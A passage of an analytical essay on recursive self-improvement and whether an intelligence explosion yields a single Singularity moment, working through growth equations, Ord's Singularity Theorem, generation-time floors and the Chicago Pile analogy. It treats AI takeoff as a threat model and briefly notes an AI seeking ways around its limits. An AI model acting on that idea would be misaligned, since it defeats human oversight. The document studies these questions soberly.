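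Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth could not speed up at all, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. In AI research, that last tenth might be running experiments or training large models, and researchers would have to wait for the results however intelligent they were.

### Superintelligence without a loop

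Vinge's four routes to the first superhuman mind are computers, networks, interfaces and biology, and a loop could start from any of them. The LessWrong reference page allows for an intelligence explosion among people with altered genes or computers in their brains, and Chalmers agrees that an enhanced person might find further enhancements. He suspects this would be at best a first stage, because biological brains are slow and their architecture may limit them. But none of Vinge's routes requires a loop to continue once superhuman intelligence exists.

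A single jump in speed might be enough for a Singularity. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, a speed-up of about 160 million times. He thinks the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. Engineers might create one by running many uploads very fast. If they did this once and then stopped, they would have something close to superintelligence without a chain of machines designing better machines.

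Max More doubted in 1998 that speed alone would change much. He argued that a very fast human mind would still have to run experiments, wait for their results and work with slower people. He also pointed out that communities of researchers already divide up their thinking but haven't made themselves more intelligent by doing so. The Manhattan Project partly supports his view, because much of its time went into building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. A team that thought millions of times faster would have finished the theory almost at once, but would still have had to wait for the plants to be built.

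Ordinary human work on AI could also produce the decisive leap, and Yudkowsky came to think so too. In 2008 he had debated Hanson on whether AI would "foom", or take off suddenly, and his case centred on self-improvement. He returned to the question in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, after DeepMind built a program that taught itself the board game Go without any human games to learn from and reached a superhuman level in three days. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them, because people had improved and simplified the design. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

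Playing against itself made the program better at Go but no better at designing Go programs, so it fails the seed-AI test even though it did, in a sense, improve itself. A more serious objection to the example, which Yudkowsky acknowledged, is that Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

When Yudkowsky discussed the likelihood of a hard takeoff in a September 2021 chat, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how quickly simple systems improved when people gave them more computing power. He could now imagine scaling a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement, with fast gains well before any foom began.

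The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this later that year in a dialogue they published. Ngo argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was so important. Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant self-improvement as a way for already capable AI to go much further, not as the way to reach human level. This does not fit very well with his 1998 essay, in which the seed could be "far less than human" and still grow into a superintelligence. But his later position is coherent, since people may build the first superhuman system by ordinary means and the loop may matter only after that.

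A loop of self-improvement can also run without producing superintelligence. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly. Each improvement would help the machine make the next, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Chalmers considers a case with even less growth, in which successive generations gain 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, the total gain would be only about 21%.

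Some real systems have levelled off even sooner. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement stops after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models have often made their answers worse.

### What is the "self"?

An AI company that wants a better model might let its current model edit itself, have it build a new model from scratch, or give it to the staff as a tool. People call all three recursive self-improvement, but the "self" is different in each.

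An AI that edits itself fits the phrase best, although it may change only part of itself. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four layers that a system might change: its instructions, its memory and stored skills, its weights (the numerical values it learned in training), and the surrounding code that directs its work. An agent that rewrites only the surrounding code may leave the underlying model unchanged.

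An AI that builds a better successor doesn't improve itself, because the improvement is in the new machine. Yet Chalmers's argument describes this case, since each of his machines creates the next one. He also suggests that an AI+ might realise that creating successors is against its own interests.

In the third case, the company, including its staff, improves itself. This is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad usage, and it resembles the slow two-step loop of Yudkowsky's Horizon. The loop already exists with human staff, though replacing them with AI might make it much faster.

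"Recursive" is a stricter condition than "self" because it requires the product of one round to help make the next. A model that writes code for its successor meets this condition, but one that its developer only rents out to hospitals does not, even if the income pays for research, because money from any other source would be just as useful.

Zhang and colleagues think full self-improvement probably requires a system to have an adequate description of itself. They take the idea from von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that below a certain complexity, machines can make only simpler machines, and that above it the process of building machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". This remark is much closer to an intelligence explosion than his remark about an "essential singularity", which Ulam recalled.

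Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have such a complete self-description. But their requirement applies only to a system that improves itself entirely on its own. A company can use trial and error instead, and evolution produced human brains without any description of them. Chalmers's answer to Aleksander works here too.

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, thinks self-improvement runs into trouble when a system is cut off from everything else. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a closed loop to microphone feedback, which ends in noise. The system needs a signal about what counts as better and a source of variety. Teams of AI agents are usually copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. Training on tasks whose answers a computer can check has made models much better at programming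 and mathematics, but Salvaggio doesn't think this shows they have improved at everything else their own development requires, such as recognising that a line of research has failed.

This last point is a concrete version of Chalmers's worry that one ability might explode without the others. The objection is convincing for closed loops, but AI companies don't run them. They get new information from experiments, users and their own employees. Salvaggio's argument therefore mainly challenges people who say recursive self-improvement starts when the last human leaves the loop. If the humans were supplying the signal, the loop might get worse when they left.

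### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought expand the "self" in self-improvement differently, by asking which parts of AI production would have to improve. They describe three loops. The table gives their rough estimates of how likely each loop is to speed up on its own once AI does all the work, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. They measure that distance in effective computing power, which counts a more efficient algorithm as extra hardware.

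| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

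The software loop is likely to come first, because all the work is virtual and the companies can generate the data to automate it. Once AI takes over a loop, progress speeds up at first but may then slow if the loop is too weak. The loops add together, however, and the three writers put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war.

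They also describe two ways the process could be drawn out. In one, the first two loops are too weak, and an explosion that needs new factories begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the other, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and slower explosions follow. Historians could then choose among several starting points for the Singularity in the second scenario.

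The percentages are judgements based on limited data. The order of the delays is more reliable, since building a factory takes longer than training a model, although AI might shorten both. The order also affects where a takeoff could happen. A software loop could run inside one company that already had enough chips, but a production loop needs mines, power stations and factories, probably in several countries. The "self" that improves is then a large part of the industrial economy, and recursive self-improvement differs little from the very fast economic growth that Hanson and Nordhaus had in mind.

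### Four cases

Suppose a company's AI systems design their own successors with no human help, but each gain is half the size of the last. Their ability levels off about a fifth above where it began, still below that of the best human researchers. This is recursive self-improvement even in the narrow sense, but it would not be a Singularity under any of the main definitions, because the feedback is not runaway and no superhuman mind appears.

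Suppose instead that governments ban AI systems from working on AI or computer chips. Human engineers bring AI up to human level and no further, and vast numbers of copies work in the rest of the economy. There is no loop of self-improvement and no superintelligence, so Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky (in 1998) would not call this a Singularity. Hanson might, if the economy moved to a much faster mode of growth, and so might Kurzweil, if human life changed deeply and irreversibly.

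Writers agree much more that a Singularity has occurred when there is both a loop of self-improvement and superintelligence, although Vinge and Eden would still disagree about a soft takeoff. For example, if each generation improved on the last by 10% and took three months, Chalmers's hundredfold rise would take about twelve years.

The hardest case is a superintelligence that human engineers build and that never designs a successor, either because the law forbids it or because the system declines. This can be a Singularity under Vinge's two claims. Yudkowsky's 1998 definition excludes it, and so does Chalmers's, since he says that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity".

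If a Singularity requires a loop of self-improvement, people would oddly have to look up how a laboratory had made its machine to find out whether a Singularity had taken place. Suppose two worlds have identical machines, with the same abilities and the same effects on people's lives. One machine was made without such a loop, while the other came at the end of a long chain of self-improving AIs, and neither machine builds successors. Only the second world would count as having had a Singularity.

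Someone who thinks a Singularity needs the loop could answer that the loop matters for what happens next. A machine without successors is a single step, and the world might eventually adjust to it, as it did to electricity, whereas a continuing loop would keep producing greater minds. That is a good reason to care whether change continues, but people could observe that directly, whatever the cause, and a loop that had stopped would not sustain the change either.

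## Does the mathematics of self-improvement produce a single moment?

A Singularity may not need a loop of self-improvement, but a loop could still make one sudden. In some very simple equations for such a loop, capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. If real AI followed these equations, there would be a single moment that anyone who knew the constants could calculate in advance.

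### From compound interest to a vertical line

Let A be the capability of an AI system on some scale, and A′ the rate at which it is rising. In a feedback loop, A′ depends on A itself. Economists usually write this as

A′ = kA^r,

where k sets the overall pace and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that k is 1 and that A starts at 1.

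If r is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so A grows exponentially, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. A eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date is special.

If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate. The solution is then

A = 1/(1 − t).

A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The growth is singular because infinitely many doublings fit into the time before t = 1, where the curve becomes vertical.

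The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity, and tried values closer to 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the curve diverges at t = n. An exponent of 1.5 gives a singularity at t = 2, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10 and one of 1.01 at t = 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but disappears only when the exponent reaches exactly 1.

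Since good ideas tend to get harder to find, it may seem odd that r could be above 1 at all. Ord explains how it can happen, starting from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of researchers is fixed, A has an exponent below 1, so technology cannot even grow exponentially.

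AI changes this if A measures the efficiency of AI software, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which is an empirical question. Ord adds that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, so it leaves out the main thing Good had in mind.

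### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The power law kA^r is only one of many ways in which progress could depend on capability. In general, A′ = f(A) for some function f. When capability is at the level A, the time it takes to rise by a tiny amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

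Capability diverges at the finite time t* if and only if this integral converges, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero at every level of capability from the starting level up, because otherwise growth would stall. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1, which agrees with the solution above. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite.

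With a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches a singularity. This isn't true of all growth laws, and A′ = A log A is a counterexample. Its growth rate, A′/A, equals log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time A takes to grow is given by the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A). This also rises without limit, though very slowly, so A is finite at every date and there is no singularity. If A starts at about 2.7, it passes a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) at t = 5.4 and a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros) at about t = 231.

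A small change restores the singularity. If f(A) is A(log A)² and A again starts at about 2.7, A diverges at t = 1. Moravec multiplied by more and more nested logarithms and found functions that come ever closer to producing a singularity without producing one.

In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense and thought A log A growth more plausible. He reasoned, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is only slightly more valuable to each of them, so its total value grows as n log n. He also found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

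His objection to infinity is sound, but growth could still follow a singular curve for a long time and depart from it before the curve reaches infinity. Sandberg also finds a weak point in Kurzweil's own model, which has no singularity because Kurzweil assumed that the resources for computing increase exponentially on a fixed schedule. If greater knowledge also made the economy richer, so that those resources grew in step with knowledge, the same equations would have a singularity.

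### Two early models

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model of this kind long before the recent interest in the subject. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines that can do their work. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on AI. Both c and x start at 1, and

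c′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = ac.

In the first equation, cheaper computing lets the community grow faster. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a community of fixed size would double x every four years.

For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite time, which he called the "infinity point". If R is 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the entire human community, and the infinity point comes after about four and a half years. If R is 0.01, it comes after about 21 and a half years. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times longer, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

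Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities like this in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the vulnerable part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He used hardware prices to estimate that the process would start in about forty years, in 2025, and reach the infinity point eleven years after that. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold by then, which he compared to presenting humanity with relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the other inventions of the past century in a single year.

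Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from knowledge instead of money. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. This gives a singularity, but he decided it was "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to their effect.

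He then tried a weaker assumption, that the power of each computer and the number of computers are both only proportional to total knowledge W, while people keep contributing at a steady rate. Total computing power is then W², and knowledge grows as W = tan(t), which still has a singularity at t = π/2. The formula can't describe what would happen after the singularity, because the tangent then rises from minus infinity, and an amount of knowledge can't be negative.

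### The loop runs in steps

All of these equations assume that every gain in capability, however small, immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Even microphone feedback builds up in steps. Ord notes that if the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so each step lasts that long. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well, but the steps in AI research may last months or years.

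Suppose that capability follows the r = 2 rule, but that the system improves only once in each unit of time, by adding A². Starting from 1, capability goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, ...

and the number of digits soon roughly doubles at every step. This is a ferocious rate of growth, but every number in the sequence is finite. At t = 1, when the smooth curve has already become infinite, the stepped version has only reached 2.

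The difference lies in how often the gains compound. If the system improves twice as often, adding half of A² each time, it reaches about 2.6 at t = 1. If it improves ten times as often, adding a tenth of A² each time, it reaches about 6.1. Shorter steps can raise this value without limit, but for any fixed step length it is finite. This is true even under a more explosive rule, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

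The same result holds if AI companies make small improvements all the time, rather than improving capability in steps. Ord also considers smooth growth in which today's progress depends on the capability the system had some fixed time ago. Suppose this delay is six months. Progress over the next six months then depends on capabilities that already exist and are finite, so capability can rise only by a finite amount. The same is true of every six-month period after that.

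The important quantity is therefore the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Ord warns against confusing it with the doubling time, which people quote much more often. Suppose that each step in the sequence above lasts a year. The doubling time is 12 months over the first step, then about 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2 months. It keeps falling towards zero but never gets there, because each generation still takes a year. An analyst who followed these figures could easily conclude that the doubling time would reach zero on some particular date.

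### The Singularity Theorem

A singularity is possible again if the generation time itself keeps shrinking. Ord states exactly what this would take in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. For a loop that runs in steps, capability diverges at a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times add up to a finite total.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains in capability add up to infinity.

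The first is named after Zeno of Elea, whose runner must cover half of the course, then half of what remains, and so on. The runner finishes because the infinitely many stages take a finite total time. An AI system would likewise have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy this condition because they add up to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't satisfy it because their sum grows without limit.

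The proof is short. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Without the boundlessness condition, capability stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before some fixed date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, even though, if the first round takes a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years. In the second, the generation times are 1/n^1.01, which shrink slightly faster, and the nth round adds just 1/n to capability. This loop reaches a singularity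 about a hundred years after the start, but after forty years capability has risen by only about 50, and each round would already have to take a few millionths of a billionth of a second.

Most people would call the growth in the former case abrupt and in the latter rather slow. So even in the mathematics, whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how sudden it is. The theorem does show that steps make a single point of divergence much harder to reach than the smooth equations suggest. Even if each generation of AI is a greater advance than the last, the generations must also come faster and faster, with no lower limit on how long they take.

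### What a floor does

Solomonoff observed that once the artificial community was as large as the human one, the time for the cost of computing to halve would fall from four years to two. Ord extends this idea into a series by assuming that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that AI researchers who run twice as fast need half as long for the next doubling of speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

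Nearly all of that growth happens at the very end. One day before the four years are up, computers are about a thousand times as fast as at the start. One second before, they are about 67 million times as fast, and the researchers would have to develop and manufacture the next generation of hardware in about a second.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than a quarter of a year.

| Years elapsed | Speed with no floor | Speed with a floor of 0.25 years |
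|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | Undefined | 512 |
| 6 | Undefined | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, the floor produces exponential growth instead of a singularity. Speed doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold every year, or about a millionfold every five years. This is still extraordinarily fast, but nothing special happens at the four-year mark.

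Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the surrounding code that directs its work, in seconds. But this quick loop improves only a small part of the system, and Ord expects it to run out of useful changes unless the slower parts improve too. His view is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. The Forethought researchers allowed about three months for training a new model, and AI may well shorten that. But even a floor of one minute would be enough to avoid a singularity.

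If each round of the loop raises capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a machine pace. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling might come from physics, from the kind of hardware or algorithm in use, or from a lack of suitable training data, so it could be far below the highest intelligence possible.

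Someone might date the Singularity to any of four points in this sequence: the start of the acceleration, the time when the growth rate is climbing fastest, the arrival at machine speed, or the point where growth begins to slow, which is the Inflexion Point from the 1998 discussion. Years could separate these points, and the transitions between phases would probably be gradual. The table has a sharp corner at three and a half years only because the floor in the example is perfectly rigid.

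Even a model without acceleration can produce a definite date. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same, so the lines cross on an exact date. People might still find the crossing sudden, because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more than differences between minds far below it. But the date comes from choosing the human level as a threshold, not from a feedback loop.

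### Infinite on one scale, finite on another

All these models treat capability as a number, but researchers don't agree on how to assign one. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly linearly over time. But Elo is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning against a fixed opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential.

Taking the logarithm of a measure cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level in a finite time, so does its logarithm. Anyone testing for a singularity can therefore use either the measure or its logarithm, as Ord points out. The choice can affect a test for faster-than-exponential growth, because the logarithm of a quantity growing that fast may grow only exponentially or more slowly.

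The choice of scale also matters for singularities when one scale has a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of the tasks in a fixed set, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The middle column rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. The right-hand column describes the same system but equals 100/(10 − t), which has the same shape as the r = 2 curve. It diverges in the tenth month only because the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

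The infinity in the table is a coordinate singularity, meaning that it disappears under a different choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one singularity at the edge and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge is also a coordinate singularity. The one at the centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates can remove. This use of "essential singularity" has little to do with the term in complex analysis, which Ulam may have been thinking of.

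Ord thinks the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could behave somewhat like the right-hand column. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. This could become infinite if the model were perfectly reliable at a certain range of computer work, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn while working. Even infinite computing efficiency might not produce an AI that surpassed people at everything, because the AI might still do badly at tasks where success is hard to score.

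### Why data cannot settle it

The blow-up condition depends on how f(A) behaves all the way to infinity, which nobody can measure. Suppose that years of data fit f(A) = A² perfectly while capability rises from 1 to 1,000. There will be a singularity if the function continues in the same way, but not if it becomes a straight line at 1,001, and the data are compatible with both until capability passes 1,000. Similarly, growth that has been exactly exponential so far could turn singular later.

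To get further, you have to assume a formula and estimate its constants, and the conclusion may depend mostly on which formula you assume. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Anyone who assumed a power law would infer that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

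Even the right formula might not tell us whether a singularity will occur, because the constants may be too close to the boundary between growth that produces one and growth that doesn't. In Moravec's solution, an exponent of 1.01 gives a singularity at t = 100 and an exponent of 1 gives none. At t = 1 the two curves have reached 2.73 and 2.72, and existing tests of AI are much too noisy to detect such a difference.

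World population followed a singular curve for a very long time before its growth slowed. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this history as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people. In his equations, population grows in proportion to its own square, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg reports that several researchers found that such curves fitted the historical figures well. In a well-known calculation published in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues put that date at Friday 13 November 2026. But the figures had stopped following the curve by about 1970, as families became smaller. Although the feedback loop was real, it ended in a gradual slowdown that took decades.

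Hanson found that a few successive exponential modes of growth, each much faster than the one before, fit two million years of world output better than a single hyperbola did. On his reading, there were several relatively quick transitions instead of one long approach to infinity. The two formulas describe much the same history but lead to very different expectations.

### Defining the Singularity as an infinity

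Some writers nevertheless define the Singularity as divergence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* argues that an infinite limit is less ambiguous than the alternatives. It also points out that an equation can describe growth accurately for a limited period even if it fails later, and Sandberg agrees. In physics, a singularity in a theory often marks where some other process must take over. A singularity in a growth model could similarly indicate roughly when the present pattern must end, but not what follows or how abruptly.

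The most detailed proposal of this kind is from Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They define an AI singularity as capability going to infinity at a finite time, or its rate of increase going to infinity as it approaches some finite level. They explicitly exclude growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges. Their main result is close to the one for power laws. If capability I always grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, it diverges no later than

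T = I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)).

With p = 2 and both other constants equal to 1, this gives T = 1, as before.

Jafari and colleagues begin with a loop that runs in separate updates, as Ord does. They then derive a smooth equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. A loop with a minimum generation time cannot have that limit, so their derivation assumes that the obstacle Ord considers most important is absent.

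They also propose a test. Companies would record power use, data transfer rates and test scores, estimate p over a moving window, and treat a value clearly above 1 as evidence for the singular regime. A value of 1 or less, together with a suitable upper limit on growth, would "certify" that no singularity is coming. Ord's argument applies to both verdicts. The theorem requires p to stay at 1 or below for all sufficiently large I, but a company's records cover only the capabilities its systems have already reached. The estimates could still be useful as a warning sign, and Ord would give them about that much weight.

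Some limits on growth come from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with limited power can process only a limited amount of information per second. This limit rules out a singularity in the equations only if the capability gained from each bit grows no faster than roughly in proportion to existing capability. If it grows faster, capability could diverge even with a fixed power supply.

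A further difficulty is that their scale for capability has an upper limit. They measure capability by the logarithm of the ratio between a model's error on a set of tests and the lowest possible error. If the present error is three times the minimum, capability can rise by at most the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 units. Capability therefore cannot go to infinity, and the main form of their singularity could never happen. Subtracting the minimum error instead of dividing by it would give a scale with no upper limit. Rescaling the test errors can also change the value of p, contrary to what they state, because steady exponential growth has p = 1 on one scale and p = 0 on the logarithm of that scale.

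These problems are probably fixable, but a more basic drawback is that the definition, though exact, describes something few people mean by the Singularity. It would count a system that became perfect at a fixed set of tasks, if people chose to measure it by the number of tasks per failure, but exclude the loop that reached a number of 620 digits in two years, or an AI whose speed grew 16-fold every year until it had far surpassed humanity.

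All the models also reduce AI to one or two numbers, and they usually assume that the rule connecting them never changes. The simpler ones leave out competing companies, shortages of chips or electricity, and regulators. These simpler models also treat the length of each round as known in advance, although in practice it would vary at random. The omissions don't all exaggerate the danger of an explosion, since Sandberg's survey includes models in which capital and knowledge together produce a singularity that neither could produce alone.

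Human decisions appear in these equations only as constants. In Solomonoff's model, the infinity point depends on R, the amount people spend on AI each year. Any positive R, sustained long enough, leads to infinity. If R is zero, the artificial community never starts to grow, and computing power per dollar keeps doubling every four years.

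## Could self-improvement be continuous and still count as an event?

A loop with a minimum generation time never reaches infinity, so the growth equations contain no moment to call the Singularity. But a smooth process can contain another kind of event. If a man owes £10,000 at 5% interest and pays back £490 a year, the debt grows forever, but if he pays £510 a year, he eventually clears it. If he raised his payment from £490 to £510 a penny at a time, the debt would go from growing forever to eventually being cleared as the payment passed £500, even though each increase was small.

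In a jump, the quantity itself goes from one value to a much higher one without passing through the values in between. A threshold is a value at which something else changes as the quantity moves smoothly through it. Some thresholds exist only because people chose them, like the human level in Sandberg's linear takeover. But the debt behaves differently above and below £500 even if nobody has calculated that figure.

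### Chicago Pile-1

In discussions of AI, the usual example of such a threshold is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. The key number is the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Adding uranium raises k because a neutron then meets more atoms on its way out. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so inserting a rod covered in it lowers k.

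If k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a family that dies out. The average family has 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) members, so a steady trickle of stray neutrons keeps the pile at a steady level. That level is 10 times the trickle when k is 0.9, 100 times when it is 0.99 and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the level keeps climbing.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team drew a control rod out of the pile in stages. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* recounts that in the morning, Fermi pointed to the spot on the graph where he expected the trace of neutron activity to stop, and it stopped there a few minutes later. According to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, the team pulled the rod out another six inches at 3:20 in the afternoon, and the trace rose and levelled off again. Five minutes later, Fermi asked for another foot and said that the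 trace would now keep climbing without levelling off.

By then k was about 1.0006. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, gives the same figure. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings multiplied the count by 16,384, which agrees with the 16,000-fold rise given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

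The other figures are consistent too. At 0.06% growth per generation, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons are "prompt" and appear far sooner, but about 0.6% are "delayed" because they come from the later breakdown of the fragments of split atoms. These delayed neutrons account for nearly all of the average generation time. Without them, k would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

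The pile therefore had two thresholds. The reaction sustained itself once k rose above 1. Above about 1.006, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained it, and the doubling time would soon have fallen from minutes to fractions of a second. Fermi knew about both thresholds and kept k well below the higher one.

The moment when k passed 1 can be dated to within a few minutes, and it happened in one building, but the change was hardly abrupt. The trace climbed after 3:25 much as it had after 3:20, so a spectator who didn't know the value of k would have had to wait to see that it would not level off this time.

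Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", and he uses the pile mainly to distinguish three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because the returns on more thinking fall so quickly that reinvesting them soon adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. He calls such an AI "prompt critical", so his explosion requires short generations as well as a high k.

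He also points out two differences between AI and uranium. An AI might look for ways around anything that limits it, whereas a pile does not push the cadmium rod back out. And Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the pile would become critical, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same for AI.

### A reproduction number for AI research

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander found the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction confusing. He saw nothing in AI that corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself already seemed "critical" to him.

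Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a counterpart, which is the rising difficulty of research. His model covers a whole research operation, including its human staff, and rests on three quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
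- The hardness, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability rises and the easier ideas run out.

They combine into what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

reproduction number = χa/σ.

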